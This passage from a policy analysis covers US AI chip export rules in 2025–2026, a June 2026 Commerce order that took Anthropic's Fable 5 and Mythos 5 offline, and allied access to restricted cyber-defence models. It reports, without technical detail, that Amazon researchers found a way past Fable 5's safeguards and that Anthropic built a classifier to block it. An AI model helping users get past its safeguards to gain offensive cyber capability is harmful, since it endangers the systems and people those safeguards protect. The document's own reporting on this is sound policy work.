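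The caps would have done less to stop smuggling. A smuggler could have bought up to 1,700 chips a year through each front company, as long as the company hid any Chinese parent. To catch this, BIS would have had to spot the pattern in exporters' notices. BIS conceded that there was some risk of diversion even in allied countries with robust export controls.

Nvidia, which had a lot to lose, argued that the rule would hurt American competitiveness without improving security. The cap insulted every country it covered, but it would have done practical harm to only a few ambitious ones. At roughly $30,000 per H100, the 50,000 chips allowed under the cap would cost $1.5 billion, and few of these countries were about to spend that much. But in February 2025 the European Commission announced plans for AI gigafactories with around 100,000 advanced chips each, and one in Poland would have needed twice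 the national cap.

### Withdrawal and a long gap

The Trump administration dropped the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) justified the decision on the grounds that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to second-tier status. The new administration thus accepted the allies' main complaint. Some governments protested, which takes little effort, but because nobody ever enforced the caps, we can't know whether capped countries would have hedged.

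Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance* (2025) notes that BIS promised a replacement but did not say when it would come or what it would contain. In the meantime, BIS published advice on preventing diversion and on chips used to train AI models, which Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists.

The replacement took 18 months. Until then, the official regulations still listed the favoured countries in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), above an empty list for countries that had earned a higher cap. Companies couldn't be sure which parts of the rule still applied, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

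The confusion may have helped China. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed that a company with a Chinese parent needs a licence for advanced chips wherever it is located. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that Chinese companies might have been able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without a licence for about 18 months, though Trump officials disputed that there had ever been a gap. By the end of May, BIS (2026) had also begun to consider licences for sales of H200-class chips to China itself.

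### The rule of November 2026

BIS released the replacement on 16 November 2026, the day after ten Pax Silica members signed the San Francisco Declaration, and it took effect on 19 November. The new rule restricts only the countries that BIS names as a concern, whereas the 2025 rule required a licence for every country and then exempted friendly ones.

About 40 countries already needed licences, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to this group, citing "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" (quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). American companies can still receive chips in these five countries without a licence if the exporter reports the sale. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, where only certain pre-approved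 organisations are exempt. Singapore and the Emirates belong to Pax Silica, so membership doesn't guarantee unrestricted access to chips. Poland and Portugal no longer face a cap, and BIS has abolished the control on model weights.

The new rule also covers data centres that rent out computing power, which Johnson (2026) emphasises in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. A data centre anywhere in the world now needs American permission to give companies from China or other barred countries access to more than 12 million units of processing performance, or about 760 H100s. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. The rule is extraterritorial, but it is fairer than a national cap in one respect, because it applies equally in Amsterdam and Jakarta and an operator can avoid the licence requirement by changing whom it serves.

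But its legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise companies that its regulations didn't cover computing services, and had supported a bill to give it the power to regulate them. The announcement credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government. An ally that spends money to comply can't be confident the rule will last.

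Some partners are also worse off. Israeli chip designers can't qualify as "authorized" under the new rule, so Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for any that BIS hasn't already approved. Shortly before the release, Malaysia's trade minister had said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, but BIS still put Malaysia on the list. That may be reasonable, since a promise to collect information isn't enforcement, but Malaysia now needs to know what would get it off the list. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a mechanism for adding more countries.

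### The American AI export programme

On the day it released these restrictions, the Commerce Department announced help for American companies that sell AI abroad. Under an order from President Trump, it chose 33 consortia for the American SI (“super intelligence”) Exports Program. Nineteen companies, including Microsoft and IBM, lead the consortia, which the department chose from 78 applications, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs*. Salesforce is another lead company, and the chosen groups get priority in export reviews, according to Stan (2026) in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*.

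Each consortium offers a complete package of hardware, data tools, models, security measures and applications for particular industries. The government helps with finance and introductions to foreign buyers, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*. Since 30 November, companies have also been able to apply as a group formed for a single deal, supplying only the parts the buyer wants. Selection doesn't guarantee a contract.

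Under the two announcements, a buyer in Jakarta now needs a licence for advanced chips and will probably get one faster if it chooses an approved American package. That may suit a country that wants working AI quickly, but it also increases the dependence on American technology that already worries governments.

Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warned that the programme could approve deals that companies would have made anyway. They wanted the administration to use it as economic statecraft. The administration could do this by giving priority only to packages whose foreign data centres meet a published security standard. Priority currently goes to the American seller, and a government that polices smuggling well gets no obvious credit for it.

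### What a tier needs to reward conduct

A government that improves its export enforcement must pay for inspectors and court cases, and its companies may lose some sales. Suppose this costs $300 million to set up and a higher tier is worth $100 million a year. If promotion is certain, the country breaks even in three years. If officials see only a one-in-four chance because nobody has told them what Washington wants, the expected benefit is $25 million a year, which takes twelve years to cover the cost. Both periods are much longer than the four months the Diffusion Rule lasted.

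Published criteria would raise that chance, as long as outsiders can check whether a country meets them. Washington could ask whether a country requires a licence to re-export AI chips, how many data centres its inspectors visit each year, and how quickly it answers a query about a missing shipment. The "ecosystem" criterion of 2025 was too vague for governments to know whether they had met it.

Countries also need a way to move into a higher tier. Under the 2025 rule, a capped government that gave security assurances could get its cap doubled, but BIS described no way for it to join the favoured group and set no standard that favoured countries had to keep meeting. A yearly review using the same criteria for everyone would have given capped countries such as Portugal a reason to meet those criteria, and favoured countries such as Spain a reason to keep meeting them.

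The argument against publishing criteria is that a country can meet them on paper while its customs officers take bribes, and the evidence of this may be secret. But Washington could tell the government which criterion it had failed without revealing the evidence. The EU is harder to grade because chips that enter through a careful member state can leave through a careless one. Grading companies avoids some of this difficulty. The validated routes of 2025 graded companies against written security conditions and offered a large reward for meeting them, but BIS abolished the routes in November 2026 along with the caps.

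## Cutting off foreign users: the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

The AI Diffusion Rule would have left people abroad free to use American models over the internet, but on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from foreign nationals. The order treated a user in Ottawa the same as one in Beijing. Anthropic couldn't tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone.

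### From release to return

Anthropic had released the two models on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its scheme for helping organisations find flaws in important software before attackers do. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, the EU had negotiated access to Mythos 5 in early June for its cybersecurity agency, ENISA.

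By Thursday Amazon had told the administration that its researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. On Friday senior officials held three calls with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. At 5:21 pm Eastern time the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. He required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to "any 'foreign person' wherever located" (quoted in News Times, 2026). He also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Both models were offline worldwide within hours.

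Lutnick relaxed the order two weeks later in a second letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes. He let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to approved American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, including their foreign employees. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

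On 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 access for its other Glasswing partners, in the United States and abroad. So for a few days, some American infrastructure companies could use a defensive tool that their counterparts in allied countries had lost.

### The law behind the letter

BIS, the department's export control bureau, usually restricts a product by publishing a rule. It can act faster with an *"is informed" letter*, in which it tells one company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies at once. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that BIS had used such letters before to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that these letters don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which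 review licence applications, and that no such review took place before the June letter (S&P Global, 2026).

Lutnick relied on two provisions. The first is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence if an item might reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The second, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking skills give the military-intelligence argument some factual basis. But the law firm knows of no precedent for using that argument against every foreign person in every country. Lutnick didn't explain why the rule should cover users with no obvious connection to Russian military intelligence, such as a hospital in Toronto.

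It is also unclear whether using a model counts as an export. The user types a question and gets an answer, while the weights stay on American servers. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that remote use of cloud software isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests its members thought BIS lacked the power to regulate it.

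Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how the department might answer. The department could point to *distillation*, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. If users can extract a model's abilities this way, giving them access is a little like handing over the technology. But in a similar case, the deemed-export rule doesn't cover a program's *object code*, the version that computers run, even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

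Rozenshtein suggests a different argument, that some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology, for instance if they contain information needed to build cyberattack tools. This would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify blocking the whole model only if Anthropic's filters couldn't stop them. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. The controls ended a week later, and the legal question was still unsettled in late July.

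### Why a bar on foreigners shut out Americans

Export law defines a foreign person as anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any company incorporated outside the United States. A website can usually guess a user's country from their internet address, but not their citizenship. If Anthropic had blocked foreign addresses, it would have shut out an American in Berlin and still served a German student in Boston. To comply fully, it would have had to check the immigration status of every user, including the staff of every company that used its models. It had no system for this, and the order took effect immediately. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need such checks.

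The ban also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, say that up to 70% of technical staff at leading American AI companies are foreign-born, and conclude that such a ban locks most engineers out of their own models. That conclusion probably overstates the effect, since many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents. But as Rozenshtein pointed out, even a narrower ban could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

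The US government may not have been trying to hurt its allies when it cut off foreign users. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted Fable 5 off the market for everyone and used export law because they knew it would have that effect. IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, likewise thinks the order reached foreigners because export control was the only legal tool immediately available. If both are right, allies lost access because American law had no procedure for recalling an AI model.

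An ally that accepts this should worry less about American hostility but almost as much about losing access again. According to S&P Global, Kessler told the House committee that developers have now seen that BIS can restrict a model if they don't follow the government's voluntary review process.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

The administration says it acted as a last resort. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the flaw made a cyber weapon usable. Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat* relays a Politico report in which officials said that the National Security Agency had reviewed Amazon's findings and thought they showed a serious vulnerability. One official said the administration had spent hours "begging them" to cooperate. *Trump admin says Anthropic's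 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that another senior official blamed the company's "recklessness".

An official also told Axios, in a remark quoted by Transformer, that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps for a few weeks. If the government needed time to protect its own systems, a better safeguard on Fable 5 wouldn't have been enough.

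Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter gave no specific details of the danger and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. The company also said that other public models could do what Amazon had reported, and that recalling models on such evidence would stop nearly every new release in the industry. A person familiar with its position told Politico that the White House never asked Anthropic to work together on the problem and instead gave it 90 minutes to take the models down.

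These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because each side may be describing a different part of the same afternoon. A person close to Anthropic said that officials first contacted the company around noon and that Amodei joined them about an hour and a quarter later. The letter arrived some four hours after that, which left enough time for a lot of pleading followed by a 90-minute ultimatum.

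The public evidence favours Anthropic on how dangerous the flaw was, though most of it comes from Anthropic. The company later found in tests that several weaker models could do everything Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the report, thought it showed ordinary defensive work, according to The Coffman Chronicle's *Anthropic and White House Clash Over Fable 5 Restrictions*. Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing body, judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Kessler had pointed to CAISI when a member of Congress asked who in the department assesses such risks. The NSA may have seen something that outsiders haven't, but nobody can check that.

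On 18 June two Republicans and two Democrats in the House asked Lutnick for the evidence behind the order. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked whether unrestricted models had the same ability, whether Anthropic had been free to fix the problem first, and what would persuade the department to restore access.

Some people suspected that the order was motivated by a grudge against Anthropic. The Pentagon had already labelled the company a supply chain risk after it sought limits on military use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. But on 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI also limited the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. So officials were worried about more than one company, even if they treated Anthropic more harshly.

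### What allies and security experts said

The order came three days before the G7 summit in Évian, France. Andrea Renda, a researcher at the Centre for European Policy Studies, told Fortune (2026) that the other six members were "quite annoyed and upset". Their leaders were more measured in public. Newsday (2026) reported from the summit that President Macron said it was a "good thing" that American officials recognised the danger of frontier models, but called the response "strictly nationalist". He also warned that American AI companies might lose value if access to their products could disappear overnight.

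Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that "nobody has done anything wrong in the situation," but that countries would be doing something wrong if they failed to diversify. He connected this to his existing policy of reducing Canada's dependence on American trade (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). According to Semafor, the EU responded that the decision showed its need for "technological sovereignty". Alexandra Geese, a German member of the European Parliament, said that Washington saw Europe as an enemy.

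Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, had his government lobby the White House for an exemption over the weekend, but a source close to President Trump told The Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web. UK AISI had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the release. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that a minister reminded the House of Lords of this on 16 June and said that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations with early access to both models. So the ally that had contributed most to the model's safety lost access along with everyone else. Another government deciding whether to pay for a testing body could reasonably conclude that having one wouldn't protect its users from a cut-off.

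In India the order prompted calls for a sovereign AI fund of ₹500 billion a year (about $5 billion) and for greater use of open-source and Chinese models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*. Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think model already builds on Qwen, a freely downloadable model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They present such choices as a rational response to American unreliability, but don't show that the Emirates chose Qwen because of the order.

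More than 100 cybersecurity executives and experts from the United States and allied countries signed an open letter asking Washington to lift the restrictions. Reported totals range from more than 80 in Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* to more than 170 in DW, perhaps because people kept signing. The signatories argued that the order took the strongest tools away from defenders while China's abilities were advancing quickly. Some came from technology companies with a commercial interest in open access, but the point about defenders was right, at least for Mythos 5. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban covered cyber defenders from America's international partners.

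### Plans that were already under way

European politicians made many announcements in the days after the order, but judging by the dates, some were probably not a result of it.

| Measure | Timing | Evidence that the order caused it |
|---|---|---|
| EU technology sovereignty package | Presented days before the order | None |
| British sovereign AI investment of £1.6 billion | Described to the Lords as current policy on 16 June | None |
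| French intelligence agency replaces Palantir | Announced on 16 June | Weak, since four days is too short to choose a supplier |
| French government adopts a model based on Mistral's technology | Announced on 16 June | Weak, though the prime minister cited the cut-off |
| More French money for AI | Pledged at the summit on 17 June | Plausible, but a pledge is not a budget |
| Indian fund of ₹500 billion a year | Proposed after the order | Good for the debate, but the fund is only a proposal |
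| EU action plan on cybersecurity and AI | July | Plausible, but it seeks access to advanced models |

The European Commission wrote its sovereignty package before the order. *Fable 5* (Szczepanski, 2026) calls the timing "almost cruel" because the Commission had to comment on the shutdown just days after presenting its plans for independence. In Britain, the technology secretary had already announced in April that the country would work with other "middle powers" on AI security (ARY News, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). *UK Sovereign AI* (University of Bristol, 2026) describes further British announcements at London Tech Week, held the same week as the order.

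France's prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced that the country's domestic intelligence agency had chosen a French company, ChapsVision, to replace Palantir, an American company whose software helps intelligence agencies process large amounts of data. In the same speech, he said that France couldn't rely solely on the goodwill of certain partners for its AI models, according to *Mythos Export Controls?* (Kim, 2026). The order gave Lecornu a good argument for the change. But an intelligence agency can't evaluate a new system and agree a contract over a weekend, so officials had very probably been working on the decision for some time. Germany's domestic intelligence agency has also changed supplier, which fits a longer European trend.

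India's push for its own models had also begun earlier. Outlook Business reports that the government had earlier in the year chosen 12 companies to build them, and that one of these, Sarvam AI, was already in advanced talks with investors.

Competitors quickly used the order in their marketing. The Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model the next day and advertised it as free of borders, while Sakana AI in Japan promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser say that this was no coincidence. They may be right about the advertising, but Z.ai must have started training the model before the order. Chinese models' share of use on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had grown from under 2% in late 2024 to about 61% in 2026. That growth took more than a year, so an order in June can't explain most of it. Cohere, a Canadian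 developer, reported a lot of new interest from abroad, but it had an obvious reason to say so and didn't report any contracts.

None of this clearly meets the earlier test for real hedging, which is that spending should rise after a cut-off and rise most in the countries affected. One reason may be that the shutdown did little direct damage. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few organisations had rebuilt their work around it, and all of Anthropic's other models stayed available. A cut-off after two years of use would do much more damage.

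It is also too early to say how much more independence allies will pay for, though the order made it easier to win voters' support for it. Governments set budgets once a year, and many of those for 2027 were still being prepared in the autumn. The cheapest forms of hedging, such as sharing less with Washington, would never appear in a budget.

### Cooperation after the order

Most practical cooperation survived. The German Marshall Fund found that trust between European and American cybersecurity officials remained strong, which it attributed to years of joint operations and intelligence sharing. In terms of the earlier calculation, these officials seem to hold an opinion of their partner that is too firm for a single bad experience to change much. Politicians without that history may react more strongly.

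The EU's July action plan, published after the order, deals with the same problem. It aims to improve Europe's ability to evaluate models and to create secure ways to access advanced ones. The second aim suggests that the EU has not given up on American AI. The US and the EU also remained committed, under their trade framework, to seeking an agreement to recognise each other's cybersecurity rules.

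At Évian, the G7 leaders discussed giving "trusted partners" access to restricted models, and the G7 Research Group concluded that members intended to pursue both sovereignty and cooperation. Five months later, nine other countries joined the United States in signing the San Francisco Declaration on sensitive technology. There was no general retreat from cooperation, though some of it may reflect a lack of alternatives more than trust, since no ally could have replaced American frontier models in five months.

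### What else Washington could have done

Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the government had only blunt tools because nobody had built any others. He wants Congress to create an agency that would review the security of frontier models under a standard process, with new powers to impose remedies proportionate to the danger. The agency would also work towards recognising allies' reviews. Rasser argues that the June episode was already a form of capture, because one company's unvalidated claims about another's product led to a worldwide shutdown. This is his reply to the usual objection that AI companies would capture such an agency or that politicians would misuse it.

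Congress had no time to create an agency, but officials could still have applied the same principle of proportion. The options below build on tools that the Commerce Department and Anthropic already had, and the list is not Rasser's.

A sudden shutdown can be reasonable when nobody knows how dangerous a flaw is, because a shutdown is reversible and an attack on a hospital may not be. But it should have a time limit, because the case for it can weaken as officials learn more. Suppose keeping the model off costs its users $20 million a day, and leaving it on would cause $200 million of damage a day if the government's fears are right. If officials think there is a 30% chance that those fears are right, the expected damage is $60 million a day, and they should shut the model down. If three days of testing reduce that chance to 5%, the expected damage falls to $10 million a day, and they should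 turn it back on.

In this example, a three-day suspension costs users $60 million and an 18-day one costs $360 million. Lutnick ordered his restriction "until further notice". He could have acted just as quickly with an order that expired after three days or three weeks unless he renewed it with reasons. A developer might wait for the deadline instead of fixing the flaw, but the power to renew would have addressed that risk. A fixed end date would also have given allies less reason to start paying for a substitute.

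In under three weeks, Anthropic trained a new *classifier*, an automated filter that checks requests and answers, and says that it blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. If officials had set a deadline and left Fable 5 running, users would have lost nothing, but attackers might have had up to 18 more days to exploit the flaw. By Anthropic's account, that would have done almost no harm because attackers could have used weaker models instead, but the government considered the risk unacceptable.

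As a compromise, Anthropic could perhaps have sent all requests related to cybersecurity to an older model, Opus 4.8, for a few weeks and left Fable 5 available for other work. Opus 4.8 already answers requests to Fable 5 that Anthropic's filters block. The change would have annoyed programmers by blocking more harmless requests during routine coding, as the permanent fix also does. Officials, who doubted the filters, would also have had to trust them to recognise cybersecurity requests. But the measure would have treated American and foreign users alike.

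**An exemption for named partners.** The order could have let the Glasswing partners keep Mythos 5 with very little added security risk. The flaw was in Fable 5's safeguards, and the partners already had Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, so a way past Fable 5's gave them little that they didn't have. Anthropic also knew who the partners were, so it didn't need to check the nationality of millions of users. Lutnick accepted this reasoning on 26 June for American organisations and their foreign staff, but kept the right to change the list "at any time".

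He could have written the same letter two weeks earlier and included ENISA and allied testing bodies, though this would not have helped ordinary users of Fable 5. Officials would have needed perhaps a few hours to review the list, or a few days to check each organisation's security too. A partner's employee might still have misused the model, or a thief might have stolen a password, but those risks existed before 12 June.

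Anthropic could in principle have applied for licences under the original letter, but it didn't know when the department would decide or by what criteria. Lutnick could have promised allied governments and operators of essential services a decision within, say, seven days. That would have been slower for them than an exemption, and it would have taken up officials' time in several departments, since State, Defense and Energy normally review licence applications. It would have added little security risk, because nobody would have got access before the review. It wouldn't have worked for the general public, because no agency can process millions of individual applications.

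Mayer Brown suggests a more permanent version, in which BIS could identify the technical capabilities that concern it and publish them as a temporary category of controlled technology. This would take longer than writing a letter and would not help in an emergency, but it would apply to every developer and let allies see which models might be restricted next.

**Notice to allies.** CEPA, a Washington think tank, notes that the order came with no warning or transition period. Officials had been in contact with Anthropic since about noon, so they had several hours to call the other G7 governments. They could have done so without describing the flaw, which would have limited the harm from a leak. Advance notice wouldn't have kept any users online, and it might have delayed the order by an hour. But it would have let ministers warn their own cyber defenders, and the ministers would have heard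 from Washington that the target was a faulty safeguard before they had to explain the shutdown to voters.

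## Giving trusted partners access to restricted models

A government can quickly exempt its partners from a cut-off only if someone has already decided who those partners are and what they may do with the model. In 2026 the developers made most of these decisions. The American government gained a say over who got the broadest permissions, while European governments mostly had to ask to be included.

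### What an ally gains

A model such as Mythos can read a program's source code, look for flaws that an attacker could use, and often write the fix. This helps defenders more if they search before attackers do. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the first 50 or so organisations with access found more than 10,000 serious flaws in under two months. The company also expected many other developers to have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months, between December 2026 and June 2027. An ally that gets access after that may be searching its software at the same time as criminals are.

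Allies get some of the benefit of restricted models even without access to them. When Microsoft patches Windows, a hospital in Lyon gets the patch too. But Microsoft can't patch the French tax system or the program that schedules Belgian trains, because it doesn't have their code.

Access to a restricted model is less useful to partners who don't fix the flaws it finds. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, surveyed companies that run IT systems for others and found that 45% took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems (Help Net Security, *EU cyber scores look healthy*, 2026). Attackers can exploit a newly disclosed flaw within days. Companies this slow already have a backlog of known flaws, and a model would mostly add to it. The German Marshall Fund is more hopeful, estimating that average repair times fell by roughly 47% in 2025 as AI scanning spread, though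 other improvements may have contributed.

### Why the supplier hesitates

An attacker can use the same search for flaws as a defender. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) says the risk is greatest when users have direct access to the model, because someone who can type any request can try to steer it from repairing a flaw to exploiting it. A partner's stolen password may be enough to get this access without stealing the model's weights.

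Partners might also pass access on, willingly or not. The October 2026 rules for Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* include, among the reasons for rejecting an applicant, the risk that someone diverts the model's abilities and the risk that a government compels access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. That is awkward for allies that put cyber defence inside an intelligence service. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, for instance, is part of GCHQ, which also hacks foreign networks.

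Washington also has to worry about its own networks, because American agencies run much of the same software as their allies. If a Spanish tester finds a flaw in a router that the Pentagon also uses, Spain knows a way into American networks until the manufacturer fixes the flaw. Spain would probably report it, but its intelligence service might prefer to keep it secret for a while. American testers face the same temptation with flaws in Spanish networks, so the risk is a better reason for strict reporting rules on both sides than for refusing Spain access.

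### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with 11 outside launch partners, all American. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists them as Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use.

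On 2 June, Anthropic extended access to Claude Mythos to about 150 more organisations based in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* cites a Financial Times list of 14 countries: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Belgium has about 12 million people, so a utility serving only Belgium would have had trouble qualifying on that basis, however important it was to Belgians.

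Ten days later, the June 2026 order took Mythos 5 offline, and foreign institutions' access was still unresolved in September, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

In August Anthropic began letting business customers have Mythos 5 scan their code and return a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but they can't give the model instructions of their own. Anthropic is also working with security companies to build Mythos into their products in this way. This kind of access should be the easiest for an ally to get. The drawback is that a defender can't ask a follow-up question, such as whether two minor flaws together would let an intruder into the control room.

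On 6 October Anthropic reorganised its Cyber Verification Program, which lets security professionals use its models with fewer safeguards, into three tiers. Existing Glasswing members moved to the highest tier, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The terms below come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* as of early December.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
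|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking whether flaws are real | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack tools | Break-in tests of critical systems such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Number of users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None; the US government takes part in the review |

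All three tiers include recent Mythos models, so they differ in what their safeguards let users do. Price is also less of an obstacle than it was. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a starting price of $8 per million input *tokens* (pieces of words) for the version current in November, compared with $25 for the first Mythos in April.

These programmes give private companies a good deal of power. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that the developers now help decide which defenders get the best tools. If two Danish banks apply and Anthropic admits only one, the Danish government has no formal part in the decision, but it will have to deal with the consequences if hackers steal from the other.

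### OpenAI's offer, and Europe's wait for Mythos

OpenAI approached Europe earlier and more eagerly than Anthropic did. George Osborne, a former British chancellor who led OpenAI's talks with the EU, wrote to the European Commission in spring 2026 to offer access to a new model, and said the company was starting to contact member states. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes Osborne as saying the aim was to ensure Europe's institutions and utilities were "properly defended". A week earlier, Anthropic had declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA about Mythos, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Analysts cited in *Az EU is hozzáférhet az Anthropic Mythoshoz*, an article on the Hungarian technology site HWSW, thought OpenAI's early cooperation could give it a commercial advantage. If they are right, an ally can improve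 its terms by negotiating with several developers at once.

Reports conflict on what access ENISA had obtained from Anthropic by June. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites the Financial Times as saying that ENISA and NATO had received access. The German Marshall Fund describes an agreement negotiated in early June. But an ENISA official said at the time that the agency had no active access, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*, and a source close to the talks told Agence Europe that the two sides still had to agree on terms (*Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*). It was also unresolved how much access Anthropic itself would have to EU systems when European bodies used the model, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*.

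The officials' version is more credible because ENISA would know whether it could log in, and Bloomberg's later account, carried by Business Standard, is consistent with it. Anthropic made an offer after a meeting in San Francisco on 29 May, but months of wrangling over the type and scope of access followed. In June, therefore, the EU had an offer in principle but no final terms or working account.

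On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that the agency was also testing OpenAI's flagship model. But ENISA didn't get Mythos 5.1, which was already out, and UK AISI reportedly didn't either. As of 4 December, there was no public sign that ENISA had received 5.1 or its successor, 5.2.

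The EU waited 104 days from the offer. The June order was in force for 18 of them, with 14 days of talks before it and 72 after. Washington probably caused more of the delay than those 18 days, since HWSW reported that Anthropic needed special permission from the American government to give the EU access, and that the government generally opposed sharing the model with foreigners. The European side also needed time to set up a secure way to use the model.

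Being a version behind matters. In Anthropic's own test of whether a model can rediscover known flaws, Mythos 5.1 found 78.3% and Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%, so the newer model missed about half as many. In principle, ENISA could now apply for the newer models through the Cyber Verification Program like any other organisation, but it would still have to negotiate any different terms, such as who may see its data.

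### The talks at Évian

G7 leaders met in Évian on 15–17 June, while Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were offline. At the opening dinner, representatives of several countries raised the idea of access for "trusted partners", mainly with Lutnick. A diplomatic source quoted in *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (Reuters, via Arab News, 2026) said the partners could be countries or companies.

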